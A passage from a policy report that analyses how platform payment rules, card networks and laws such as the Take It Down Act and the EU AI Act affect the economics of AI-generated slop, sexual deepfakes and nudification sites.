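All this makes account removals less effective than the entry condition implies. Cutting an account's life from ten months to two should discourage anyone who knows about it, but a newcomer who has heard only about the $5,500 month may start anyway. Removals would reduce supply more if course buyers heard about them before paying.

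Shame and legal risk deter some people from making content for a transgressive niche, but a small niche doesn't need many creators. If two start each month and each continues for five months, ten are active at any time, and a niche with a few thousand viewers may need only one.

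## How do platform payment rules change the sums?

An account is worth opening only if its lifetime income exceeds its costs. Platforms affect most of this entry condition because they decide whom they pay, how much and for how long, though they can't make AI video expensive again.

| Rule | What it changes in the entry condition |
|---|---|
| Minimum audience before payment starts | Discovery cost (D) rises |
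| Fewer or no ads on one video | Revenue per thousand views (r) falls, but the video stays online |
| Loss of payment for a whole channel | Account lifetime (L) ends for ad income, but people can still watch |
| Removal of the channel | L ends for all income that depends on the channel |
| Less promotion in the feed | Monthly views (V) fall and D rises |
| Demand for original or varied work | Production cost (C) rises |

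YouTube shares no ad income with a new channel until it has 1,000 subscribers and 4,000 hours of viewing within the past year. If people watch for a minute on average, 4,000 hours takes 240,000 views. The invented account from the entry condition, with 200,000 views a month at $1 per thousand, would reach that in about five weeks and miss out on $240 of ad income. A channel with 20,000 views a month would need a full year, and a slower one would never qualify. The threshold therefore excludes the smallest niches from ad income, whether or not they are harmful.

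Once a channel qualifies, YouTube judges it as a whole. Reviewers can't watch everything, so they may focus on the channel's main theme, its newest and most viewed videos, and those with the most watch time. This makes a channel devoted to one cruel theme easier to catch than a varied one. If some videos break the rules on repetitive or reused content, YouTube can stop paying the whole channel.

YouTube can also withhold money already earned through a violation, and may delay payment for up to 90 days while it investigates. If the invented account spends $60 a month on production and lasts exactly ten months, it recovers its initial $800 and makes a $600 profit. If YouTube withholds the last two months' income, the profit falls to $200. Withholding matters most for an operator who expects to lose the account and hopes to collect the money first.

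### YouTube's rules from 2025 to 2026

On 15 July 2025, YouTube renamed its "repetitious content" policy "inauthentic content" and made it clearer that the policy covers mass-produced videos. YouTube called the update minor because such videos had never qualified for payment. By June 2026, the policy's examples included AI-generated content that follows a generic template and adds nothing of the creator's own.

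Enforcement became more visible in January 2026, when YouTube terminated 16 channels under this policy, according to The Next Web's *YouTube’s AI slop purge is punishing the human creators*. The channels had 35 million subscribers and 4.7 billion lifetime views between them. The article puts their combined income at an estimated $10 million a year, which looks high because they would have needed to earn more than $2 per thousand views even if all 4.7 billion had come in a single year.

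Sixteen channels is also a small number compared with the 278 AI slop channels Kapwing had found among the most popular in their countries. If all 16 were on that list, YouTube removed about 6% of it. Even if YouTube removed that share every month, a channel would last about 17 months on average, three times as long as the invented account needs to recover its costs.

In July 2026 YouTube published guidance that named three kinds of content that cannot earn money: generic or repetitive content, unsatisfying or off-putting content, and AI personas who discuss sensitive topics such as health or money. YouTube presented the guidance as a clarification, although The Desk's *YouTube clamps down on low-quality, artificial intelligence-generated videos* (2026) calls it a new policy. Tubefilter reports that the rules had not changed and that channels would not lose payment for new reasons. Any fall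 in slop after July is therefore weak evidence that a stricter rule worked, though the clearer examples may have deterred some operators.

The off-putting category, which comes closest to describing the shocking videos on social feeds, includes content that "appears designed to shock or surprise viewers for the sole purpose of getting views". YouTube's examples include unrelated AI clips stitched together, repeated violence or loss without a coherent story, and realistic pictures of a celebrity death that never happened. Matt Halprin, YouTube's head of trust and safety, said a channel built on this material could lose payment whether or not its maker used AI. According to The Desk, the penalty applies to channels with excessive amounts of such material.

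These examples mostly describe bait for a general audience. A violent video with a proper plot, made for fans of the genre, might not count as off-putting, but it would still have to meet YouTube's separate rules on what advertisers will accept.

### Why music came first

On 4 December 2026 YouTube adopted a rule that ties music payments to how a track is made. Diab (2026), in *How we're protecting and rewarding artists as AI changes music*, announced that fully AI-generated tracks would no longer receive a share of subscription income, though they can still earn ad money. Musicians who use AI for part of a song can still earn both.

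Music executives had lobbied for the change for months. Constantin (2026) reports in *YouTube says AI music was ‘pulling money away from human artists’* that Diab described a flood of low-effort tracks but said their financial effect on artists had not been significant so far. YouTube identifies AI tracks with its own detection software, creators' disclosures and digital watermarks.

YouTube acted on subscription income but not ad income, and the difference between them helps explain why. An AI song's share of the subscription pool comes out of other musicians' payments, while an ad beside the song reduces those payments only indirectly, if the song takes away listeners. Creative Bloq's *If Apple and Spotify are cracking down on AI slop* argues that YouTube has less reason to act than music services because it is mainly an advertising business. YouTube's own reason for not banning AI music,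 which Diab gave Flynn (2026) in *YouTube cracks down on AI-generated music*, is that it prefers guardrails to removing whole categories that might find an audience.

Flynn reports that Tidal had already stopped paying royalties on fully AI-generated music and would ban it from 9 December. Spotify pays nothing for a song until it reaches 1,000 streams, which the company says helps keep money from AI tracks. Under that rule, 10,000 songs with 500 streams each would earn no royalties on their 5 million streams, whether they belonged to one operator or to 10,000 little-known human musicians. A threshold for each item is much harder on a catalogue spread across many tiny niches than a threshold for the whole account.

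### Facebook, TikTok and X

YouTube has no equivalent exclusion for AI video, and the other big platforms have their own payment criteria. The table combines Cinque's August 2026 comparison with YouTube's and TikTok's account thresholds.

| Platform | Who can earn | What determines the payment | Main limits |
|---|---|---|---|
| YouTube | Channels with 1,000 subscribers and 4,000 hours of viewing | 55% of net ad revenue on ordinary videos, 45% on Shorts | Hateful or demeaning videos may earn less |
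| Facebook | Creators whom Meta invites | Eligible views, watch time and engagement, in a secret formula | Misinformation doesn't qualify, and debated social issues may not |
| TikTok | Accounts with 100,000 views in 30 days, once a video has 1,000 eligible views | Watch time, completion, searches, engagement, location and advertising value | Videos must be original and last at least a minute |
| X, from 8 September 2026 | Eligible creators | Appearances in the home feeds of premium users | Misleading, adult or hateful posts may not qualify |

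TikTok's one-minute minimum raises the cost of earning money from AI video. The X account devoted to videos of women being strangled posted clips of about ten seconds, which would earn nothing on TikTok. If the software charges by the second, a one-minute video costs six times as much to generate as a ten-second clip. X pays only for views from premium users. If one view in 20 came from a premium user, the channel of shootings would have had fewer than 9,000 payable views out of 175,000 under this rule.

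Platforms sometimes loosen their rules. *Snapchat lowers its standards for monetising content* (Duong, 2026) describes a revision in April that deleted several quality requirements. For example, a creator's face no longer has to be visible throughout a video. If YouTube tightens its rules while Snapchat loosens them, some operators may move to Snapchat.

Facebook's programme is the hardest to plan for, because Meta doesn't publish its criteria for invitations. Social Media Today notes that anyone can express interest through the mobile app, and that 60% of the nearly $3 billion Facebook paid out in 2025 went to Reels. Shah (2026), in *Facebook lowers monetization threshold for new creators*, reported a change in June that should reduce the discovery cost, though it is little help to creators still waiting for an invitation.

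張 (2026), in *2026臉書內容營利月賺兩萬真的還假的*, a commentary on a Taiwanese news site, describes a creator whose second account waited seven months and whose third was still waiting after eight. At 200,000 monthly views and $1 per thousand, seven months without pay would cost $1,400. This is one person's experience, and the article's figures are hard to reconcile. It says most creators earn $1 to $4 per thousand views, but also that 6 to 10 million monthly views might bring in NT$10,000 to NT$20,000, which is only about 5 or 6 US cents per thousand. Perhaps most of those views don't qualify for payment.

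In March 2026, Meta also promised more reach and money for original posts and less promotion for copies (*Rewarding Original Creators on Facebook*, 2026). Neowin's *Meta explains what it does to creators who post unoriginal content* reports that creators who post unoriginal content can lose payment. A post counts as original if the account's owner filmed or produced it, and Facebook doesn't class AI-generated content as spam in itself (Tubefilter, 2026). A stolen dance video with a new face added shouldn't count as original, since minor edits to another creator's post don't qualify, but a wholly invented scene of cruelty might.

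On 2 December 2026 Meta added a penalty for hiding AI use. *Meta will start penalizing accounts that don't label 'realistic' AI content* (Bell, 2026) and *Facebook expands AI disclosures* (Hutchinson, 2026) report that Facebook and Instagram will reduce the reach of creators who fail to label it. This could affect even personas that Instagram never paid, such as Emily Hart, because they need its feed to find customers. Their operators have to choose between a label that may put viewers off and the risk of reaching fewer people. The penalty will have little effect if Meta rarely detects unlabelled posts.

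### What Meta paid for

The best evidence on how Meta enforces its payment rules concerns political accounts, most of which could have operated without AI. *Meta Caught Paying Nazis to Post on Facebook* (Landymore, 2026) reports that the Australian broadcaster ABC found neo-Nazi accounts in Meta's payment programme in August 2026, when it checked a public archive of participating accounts maintained by the non-profit What To Fix.

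Hugo Lennon, a far-right activist whom Landymore describes as having ties to neo-Nazi groups, had been in the programme since September 2025. The Noticer, a white supremacist news site, joined that November. X had banned The Noticer under its policy on hateful profiles. EMARKETER's *Meta monetization checks keep flowing to pages that break its rules* also lists an anti-vaccine campaigner and an anti-immigration group.

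Meta declined to discuss individual pages but told ABC that it had "clear policies" on payment and that "it is not Meta's role to police offensiveness". According to The Yeshiva World's *META MONEY*, it also distinguished offensive expression from content that contributes to real-world violence. Cinque reports that Meta also said it disables the earnings of creators who break its policies and may remove repeat offenders.

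That distinction explains why Meta might leave an offensive post online, but not why it should pay for it. Victoire Rio, who runs What To Fix, says Meta has a direct commercial relationship with these publishers and could arguably share liability for what they produce. Cinque is more cautious about motive. The evidence doesn't show that Meta intends to fund extremism, but its payment system can work against its safety rules.

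Nobody outside Meta knows what these accounts earned. Facebook paid about 16.2 million accounts an average of about $185 each in 2025, less than a quarter of the invented account's initial costs. A well-known agitator may have earned far more. Someone with a political cause might also have posted without being paid, in which case Meta's money didn't cause the posts.

Besides the Australian accounts, The 19th's *Ahead of the Midterms, Meta Has Paid at Least 29 Anti-LGBTQ Accounts* (2026) counted others in the same programme before the American elections. Pisoni's *Meta Has Paid Far Right Accounts for Their Posts* (2026) gives the example of a neo-Nazi cartoonist who mocked transgender suicide rates.

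Older evidence suggests that accounts can break Meta's rules for a long time before Meta stops paying them. The Social Science Research Council's *(De)monetizing Repeat Disinformers* summarises a study of 290 Facebook pages that fact-checkers had each flagged at least ten times between 2020 and 2025. Some received as many as 30 "false" ratings before Meta paused their payments. At one false rating a week, reaching 30 would take about seven months, longer than the invented account needs to recover its costs. Thirty is the extreme, though, and the typical page may have lost payment sooner.

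A page can also reach a large audience before anyone reacts. *Truth, a casualty in Meta's content monetization program* (Docot, 2026) describes PH News Now, a Philippine page created on 21 April 2026. Between 2 and 5 May, it posted six AI-generated clips twice each, in which an invented newsreader falsely promised parents up to 10,000 pesos for school supplies. The clips drew more than 1.5 million views. If the page was already in Meta's monetisation programme, they would have earned about $1,500 at $1 per thousand views.

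### What happens if accounts disappear sooner?

Suppose a platform enforces its rules more strictly, so that the monthly chance of removal rises from 10% to 25%. The average account then lasts four months instead of ten. The invented account earns $140 a month after production costs, so on average it now recovers only $560 of its $800 initial costs, and a $600 profit becomes a $240 loss.

Running ten accounts cuts the set-up cost to $30 each but leaves the $500 discovery cost unchanged. If a feed promotes new accounts quickly, as Facebook's did with PH News Now, discovery might cost only $100. The table gives the average profit or loss per account.

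| | 10% monthly chance of removal | 25% | 50% |
|---|---|---|---|
| One account | $600 | −$240 | −$520 |
| Ten accounts sharing the set-up cost | $870 | $30 | −$250 |
| Ten accounts, with discovery at $100 each | $1,270 | $430 | $150 |

In the last case, an account makes money even if it lasts only two months. AI makes this possible by keeping set-up costs low and letting one person supply ten accounts. A studio that had bought cameras and trained performers couldn't afford to lose everything every two months. Every replacement account has to find new viewers, so the platform could do more by raising the cost of finding them than by removing accounts slightly faster.

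A platform can also treat accounts with the same owner as one business. YouTube forbids people who have lost payment or a channel from using other channels to get around the penalty, and may terminate all their channels if they try. Suppose each of ten channels has a 10% monthly chance of detection, and the platform removes all ten when it catches one. The chance of catching at least one each month is 1 − 0.9¹⁰, or about 65%. The channels then last about a month and a half on average instead of ten months, and the operator loses roughly $315 per account even with a shared set-up cost. This only works if the platform can tell that the channels share an owner. DFRLab, working from outside YouTube, found signs that the 26 war channels were connected, which suggests that YouTube could find more with its access to payment details.

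### Moving to subscriptions

An operator who loses ad income but keeps the account still has an audience to sell subscriptions to. If one in 10,000 of the invented account's 200,000 monthly views produces a subscriber, and the operator keeps $8 from each, subscriptions bring in $160 a month, only $40 less than the ads did. At Emily Hart's estimated rate of one customer for every 67,000 views, about three subscribers would bring in $24, which doesn't cover the $60 production bill.

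Demonetisation is therefore most effective against operators whose viewers are just curious. Operators with devoted viewers can carry on, and they no longer have to please advertisers. Some might respond by making more extreme material for fewer people. Nobody has measured how often this happens.

The subscription site OnlyFans requires a real, verified person behind each account and allows AI-generated pictures only of that person, with a label. Sellers there still need a performer, who can refuse a request or charge more for it. Fanvue also asks for AI labels but accepts personas who don't exist, so its sellers don't have to pay a performer. On both sites, sellers earn money from their first subscriber, without having to reach a minimum number of views. Card companies' rules also limit what both sites can sell.

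Customers see Fanvue's labels only after Instagram has attracted them. Meta's new penalty for unlabelled posts applies before customers reach Fanvue, so it could reduce Fanvue's sales if Meta enforces it, even though Meta doesn't control the site.

### Creators who don't show their faces

Strict rules can also hurt people who have never used AI. Many YouTube creators explain things in a voiceover and stay off camera, often for privacy. The Next Web reports that YouTube has adjusted its recommendations to favour human faces, but whether creators appear on camera is a poor guide to whether they used AI. Doctor NOS, a creator with 1.7 million subscribers, told The Hollywood Reporter that most people making similar videos without showing their faces were losing payment.

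That is one creator's impression, and YouTube's written policies don't require creators to show their faces. They allow reused material, for example, if the creator appears in the video or explains what they added. YouTube also says that a video won't lose recommendations or ad income because it has an AI label. But written policies are little help to a creator who wrongly loses payment for a whole channel.

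Even a fairly accurate system can make many such mistakes. Suppose 100 of 1,000 faceless channels are slop and the other 900 are human. A system that catches 90% of the slop channels and wrongly flags 5% of the human ones would penalise 90 slop channels and 45 human ones, so a third of the channels that lost payment would have lost it by mistake.

In March 2026 YouTube began testing a survey that asks viewers to rate how much a video feels like AI slop on a five-point scale. People are poor at recognising AI content and are getting worse as the tools improve, so the survey may not do much to reduce errors in identifying it. It might still help identify videos that viewers dislike, however they were made.

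Higher removal risk also hurts people more when they have invested more. Suppose a human creator has put $5,000 of time and equipment into a channel that clears $500 a month. If the monthly chance of removal rises to 20%, the average channel lasts five months and its creator loses $2,500. The operator with ten AI accounts, who has spent $530 on each, still makes a profit of $170 per account, so a rule applied equally to both could drive out the human first.

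Some faceless creators have started hiring inexpensive presenters through freelance sites. If a presenter costs $50, the cost of a $60 video rises to $110, and at $1 per thousand views it needs 110,000 views to break even instead of 60,000. A presenter would probably want much more money to introduce a video of cruelty than one about canals, so a preference for real faces could restore some of the extra cost that AI removed from transgressive content. However, AI can generate presenters too, and honest creators would still have to pay for real ones.

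### A bonus that needs no AI detector

Platforms might avoid some of these mistakes by rewarding work that AI does badly, without trying to find out who used AI. *Content Platform GenAI Regulation via Compensation* (Chaimanowong, 2026) analyses such a scheme mathematically.

The model covers different tastes within one topic, such as pictures of a dog playing with a tennis ball. Each creator can make a picture by hand, which costs money but matches the creator's own taste. Alternatively, they can generate one free, but the software chooses the details at random and produces some kinds of picture more often than people want them. A creator's revenue from a picture depends on how scarce its kind is:

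revenue = (1 − γ) × (p/q)^α

Here γ is the platform's share, p is the share of consumers who want that kind of picture, and q measures how many such pictures are available. The exponent α, between 0 and 1, determines how strongly scarcity affects revenue. If α is 0.5, a kind of picture with four times the demand relative to supply earns twice as much.

Suppose 80% of people want a common breed of dog and 20% want a rare one, but the software draws the common breed 95% of the time. Let α be 0.5, let the platform keep 40%, and count each unit of revenue as $100. If everyone uses the software, a picture of the common breed earns about $55 and one of the rare breed earns $120. Someone who draws the rare breed by hand at a cost of $80 clears only $40, while the average generated picture earns about $58, so even people who love the rare breed use the software. As a result, only 5% of the pictures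 on the platform show the breed that 20% of people want.

Now the platform pays a $30 bonus for any picture that earns at least $100. A hand-drawn picture of the rare breed brings in $70 after costs, while the average generated picture brings in about $60, because only one in 20 earns the bonus. Some fans of the rare breed therefore start drawing. As they add pictures, the revenue from each one falls, until drawing pays no better than generating.

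The platform doesn't need to know how creators made their pictures, and posting many unpopular ones earns no bonus. Chaimanowong shows that, under certain conditions, schemes of this kind are among the most profitable for the platform. AI content still remains in every stable outcome of the model. If the bonus attracts so many creators that revenue falls below the threshold, the bonus disappears and they leave, which raises revenue again. For some combinations of threshold and bonus, no stable outcome exists.

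The scheme would protect faceless human creators from false accusations, but it fits the market for transgressive content less well. In the model, people who use AI make no serious effort to aim at a particular taste. Sam did make that effort when he gave Emily Hart a red cap and a fishing rod. As such targeting gets easier, more of the bonuses would go to AI operators. A niche with a few dozen viewers might also never reach the revenue threshold, however much those viewers wanted the work.

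Revenue does not measure harm either. The platform would pay the same $30 bonus for pictures of injured dogs if they were scarce and enough people wanted them.

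## Can card companies and laws close the rest of the market?

Someone who sells subscriptions or made-to-order pictures doesn't need YouTube or Facebook to pay them, but their customers need a way to pay, usually a card. A card network such as Visa or Mastercard sets the rules, a bank collects the money for the seller, and a payment processor connects the seller's website to the bank. Any of these companies can refuse a business, and the effects of such refusals are well documented in the case of email spam.

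### Spammers and their banks

In 2008 a group of computer scientists infiltrated Storm, a network of hijacked computers that sent spam, and redirected some of its links to harmless copies of the advertised sites. Over 26 days, the part of Storm they could see tried to send almost 350 million emails for an online pharmacy. About 10,500 people visited the copy of the pharmacy, and 28 tried to buy something, which is one attempted purchase for every 12.4 million emails.

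Those 28 orders would have been worth $2,732, or about $7.90 per million emails, but hiring someone to send a million emails cost nearly $80. The researchers concluded that the spammers probably owned the network, so another million emails cost them almost nothing. An operator who makes AI videos with a free generator also pays almost nothing for each additional video.

In 2011 another team bought goods from shops that advertised through spam, to find out what the spammers would struggle to replace. Domain names could cost less than $1, and thousands of companies rented out web servers, but just three banks handled payments for over 95% of the goods advertised in the spam. Opening a new account to take card payments took days or weeks, and a processor could keep some of the seller's money if problems arose.

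A follow-up study looked at what happened when brand owners bought counterfeit goods, traced the seller's account and complained to the card network. It compared 48 accounts that drew complaints with 185 that didn't, after each had fallen out of use. The seller had moved to another bank in 69% of cases with a complaint and 45% of those without. But the researchers' next purchase failed completely in only 21% of cases with a complaint, compared with 18% of those without.

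Complaints worked better against counterfeit software, where the next purchase failed in 6 of 16 cases. One manufacturer had pursued every new account the sellers opened. A woman who appears in a fake sexual picture usually can't afford to pursue sellers this way, and she may not know who they are.

State governments have tried to fill that gap. In 2025, 47 attorneys general signed a letter to Visa, Mastercard, PayPal and other payment companies. Coleman and Campbell, the attorneys general of Kentucky and Massachusetts, urged the companies to "better prevent your own complicity". According to *How to Stop Playing Whack-a-Mole*, the letter asked the companies to search proactively for sellers of sexual deepfakes as well as act on complaints.

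### Civitai without cards

Civitai, the site where people paid for pictures and add-ons through bounties, had already lost its card payments by then. Civitai (2025) says payment processors threatened that January to cut it off unless it removed all adult content. It tried to compromise, and 404 Media's *Payment Processors Force AI Site Civitai to Remove Incest and Diapers* describes its ban on content about incest, self-harm and bodily excretions. Civitai also stopped people earning money from content that showed real people.

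That wasn't enough to keep the card processor. Civitai's *Credit Card Payments Pausing May 23, 2025* (2025) warned users that the processor was about to leave, and the processor left a day early. On 22 May, Civitai's *Policy Update* (2025) announced that the site was removing all pictures and models of real people, including fully clothed ones. It said this was required to continue talks with specialist payment companies. 404 Media's *Civitai Ban of Real People Content* reports that Civitai also cited new AI laws in the United States and Europe.

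After losing card payments, Civitai kept selling its currency through gift cards and cryptocurrency, but the number of users buying it fell 53%, from 29,500 in April to 13,800 in September. Part of that drop may be unrelated to payments, because customers also lost access to models of real people the week card payments stopped.

A similar drop would hurt a small seller. The hypothetical nudification site that costs $2,000 a month to run and keeps $8 per subscriber breaks even at 250 subscribers. If only 47% of willing customers will pay without a card, it has to attract about 530 willing customers to break even. Emily Hart might have lost a larger share of customers, because Sam thought many of the men who wrote to her were in their sixties and seventies, and few of them would have bought cryptocurrency to see a picture.

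In October 2025 Civitai split its business in two. Customers can pay by card on a separate site that allows no adult content, while the original site still allows it but doesn't take cards. Users can also no longer make adult pictures with the free credits they earn through activity. The payment companies therefore led Civitai to start charging for pictures that some users had been making for free, although adult content stayed on the original site.

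### Where the models went

Removing a model from Civitai does not remove the copies people have already downloaded. 404 Media's *Hugging Face Is Hosting 5,000 Nonconsensual AI Models of Real People* found that users had organised an archive and uploaded more than 5,000 of the banned models to Hugging Face, a large site for sharing AI software. That is about 15% of the 34,439 celebrity models that researchers had counted on Civitai. Use may have fallen by much less than 85%, though, because any number of people can use one copy and users had reason to save popular models first.

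Many people moved their models to a rival site, Tensor.Art (404 Media, 2025). By July, payment companies were putting pressure on Tensor.Art too. It "temporarily" restricted pornography and depictions of real celebrities, according to 404 Media's *Payment Processors Are Pushing AI Porn Off Its Biggest Platforms*. The counterfeit software sellers had faced the same problem when they switched banks and the complaints continued.

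Others may have gone to 4chan. Medeiros and colleagues found that mentions of models and other tools on one of its boards rose briefly in July and August 2025, and suggest Civitai's ban could be the reason. But their data begin on 9 June, more than two weeks after the ban, so they can't show how common such mentions were before it. Guides that users reposted in each new thread linked to 156 add-ons for making pictures of 141 female celebrities, and to none for making pictures of men.

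4chan is a less convenient source than Civitai was. Only 0.4% of the requests for pictures in this sample got one in reply. The researchers' software read only text, so it may have missed some pictures, but a newcomer couldn't count on getting one for free. The alternative was to learn to make them. During the study, 71 users with recognisable names went from other activities to posting their own fakes, and 40 of them had previously interacted with someone who taught these skills.

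After the payment ban, these users no longer paid a fee, but they had to spend some time learning how to get the pictures. That would put off someone who wanted one picture out of curiosity, but not someone who wanted hundreds.

### Steam and itch.io

In July 2025 the pressure reached computer games. Collective Shout, an Australian group that campaigns against the sexual exploitation of women, had asked payment companies to stop serving the online shops Steam and itch.io because they sold games about rape and incest. Valve, which owns Steam, banned content that might break payment companies' standards and removed many games, especially ones about incest. Itch.io hid all its adult games from search and browsing while it reviewed them.

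About a week later, itch.io began to list free adult games again. Paid ones stayed unlisted while itch.io looked for payment companies that would accept them. Production costs hadn't changed, and makers who gave their games away could again reach an audience without any bank's approval.

The makers also had trouble finding out who had made the decision. Mastercard said it hadn't evaluated any game or required restrictions on game shops. Valve replied that its processors and banks had cited a Mastercard rule about damage to the company's brand.

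### Lawful work that loses its bank

Payment companies can refuse content that no law prohibits. This makes them useful against material that legislators haven't reached, but it also lets them suppress lawful sexual expression. 404 Media's *Massive Creator Platform Fansly Bans Furries* reports that Fansly, a subscription site for adult creators, effectively banned furry content. Furries are fans of animal characters with human traits. Fansly said payment processors had classified some of the content as "simulated bestiality", but most furries condemn bestiality, and many of the pictures are drawings with no victim.

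Card rules can also block the wrong people. 404 Media's *Stripe Forbids Sex Work, But Profits From Non-Consensual Porn* found that the payment processor Stripe refused business from consenting adult performers while it served sites that produced sexual fakes. Stripe's rule covered the sex industry, but the AI sites could present themselves as technology companies.

Mastercard took a different approach in 2021, when it began requiring adult sites to verify the people shown and keep records of their consent. The *Mastercard Impact Report* from the Free Speech Coalition, the adult industry's trade association, adds that sites must have effective policies against trafficking and let Mastercard inspect paywalled pages on request. These rules could help a woman whose picture someone uploaded without permission. But the paperwork adds a set-up cost that is hardest on small sites. If it drives out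 a performer who makes custom videos for consenting adults, some of the customers may switch to an AI tool that involves neither a performer nor a bank.

### The Take It Down Act

The Take It Down Act, which became US law in May 2025, makes it a crime to knowingly publish a sexual image of an identifiable person online without consent. The maximum sentence is two years in prison, or three if the victim is a child. The law covers AI fakes as well as photographs. For a fake of an adult, prosecutors also have to show that publishing it caused harm or was meant to.

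The Act also applies to websites and apps that mainly host users' material. Since 19 May 2026, they have had to remove such an image within 48 hours of a valid request and make reasonable efforts to remove identical copies. The Federal Trade Commission enforces these requirements and can seek penalties of more than $50,000 per violation.

Fanvue's *New Policy* (2026), published eight days before that deadline, promises to remove an image within 48 hours, look for substantially similar copies and try to stop people uploading it again. If each request takes 15 minutes and staff cost $20 an hour, handling 1,000 requests a month costs $5,000, which a large site can afford more easily than a small one.

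Fast removal gives a fake less time to attract viewers or subscribers. It has little effect on someone who makes fakes to order, because the customer has already paid. A nudification site that sends each picture privately to its customer may display nothing for the victim to report. *How to Stop Playing Whack-a-Mole* notes that the Act covers only the distribution of these images, not the tools that make them.

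Most state laws have the same gap. Of the 63 that the paper reviewed, only five explicitly target technology companies. Arkansas, for example, lets its attorney general sue providers of image generators that lack reasonable safeguards. Minnesota went further in May 2026 with a law that bars website and app owners from letting people use their services to undress someone in a picture.

The criminal penalties can only deter people who expect to be caught. In October 2025 a 4chan user asked whether the new law had led to any arrests, and another replied that it hadn't and that people were still posting celebrity fakes every day. Neither had special knowledge, but their doubts matter because people act on the risk they perceive. If someone thinks the risk is one in 10,000, a penalty they would pay $100,000 to avoid feels like a $10 cost.

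Some long-standing members of the board were more careful and had moved to private groups on Session, an encrypted messaging app. One of them said that sharing there "isn't technically covered in the law". That may be wrong, since the criminal part of the Act isn't limited to sites that must handle removal requests. Still, private groups are harder for newcomers to find than public threads, so the law may have made the material harder to find without stopping people from producing it.

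### The European ban

Since 2 December 2026, the European Union's AI Act has prohibited AI systems that produce sexual images of identifiable people without their consent, or sexual images of children. The ban applies to companies that supply such systems in the EU and those that use them professionally. The Act doesn't regulate people who use a tool for purely personal reasons, although national criminal law may still apply to them.

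A company that breaks the ban faces a fine of up to €35 million or 7% of its worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher. For a company with a turnover of €10 billion, the fine could reach €700 million. A company that runs a general image generator therefore has a strong reason to block these requests, even if they bring in only a tiny part of its income.

For small and medium-sized companies, the fine is capped at whichever amount is lower. With 1,000 subscribers, the invented nudification site would take in $96,000 a year and make a profit of $72,000. Its maximum fine would be seven per cent of turnover, or $6,720, which is less than a tenth of its profit. A regulator can also order a company to withdraw its product, which would cost this one far more than the fine. The ban is only a few days old, so there is no enforcement record yet.

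If the operator lives outside the EU and hides their name, a regulator may be unable to collect even a small fine. The regulator may have more success with the companies the operator depends on. *How to Stop Playing Whack-a-Mole* cites Indicator's audit of 85 nudification sites, which found that 62 used Amazon or Cloudflare to host or deliver their pages and 53 let customers sign in through Google. In May 2025 the best-known site for sexual deepfakes, which had more than 650,000 users, shut down after a service provider cut it off and it lost its data. Most sites keep backups, though, and spammers found it much easier to replace web servers than banks.

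### Makers who don't need a bank

An image generator that runs on a person's own computer needs no subscription and is often free. Once somebody has downloaded it, neither Visa nor the European Commission can switch it off. 4chan's users wanted these tools. About three quarters of their requests for resources were for ways to make pictures independently. About 90% of their reactions to shared add-ons were favourable, while 30% of reactions to commercial nudification tools were negative. The most committed makers among them had already largely left the paid market.

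People who promote commercial tools on Reddit respond more to money. In the same study, two thirds of the users who mentioned such a tool also posted a referral link, which could earn them free credits. In October 2025 the operator of the most-mentioned tool gave itself the right to cancel rewards and remove credits. Mentions of the tool dropped sharply, and many of the remaining ones were complaints about lost credits. Some users moved to other tools, but the drop suggests that cutting off rewards can quickly reduce advertising by people who post to earn credits.

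### Cruelty that breaks neither law

Both the Take It Down Act and the EU ban protect identifiable people from sexual images they didn't agree to. Emily Hart didn't exist, so her nude pictures violated nobody's consent. Riya Ulan is real, but the dance videos an operator took from her weren't sexual, and the operator had covered her face. The women whose bodies appear in the Down syndrome videos could also struggle to use these laws if nobody can recognise them, because they would have to show that they are identifiable. Copyright or privacy law might help them, but they would have to find the operator first.

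The AI videos of adults beating children also fall outside both laws if the children are invented and nothing sexual happens. The videos of murderous vegetables and the caricatures of Black women shouting about food benefits fall outside them too. A card company could refuse to serve a site that sold such videos, as the processors did with Civitai's incest content. But people watch them free on Facebook and TikTok, so card companies have no viewer payments to block.
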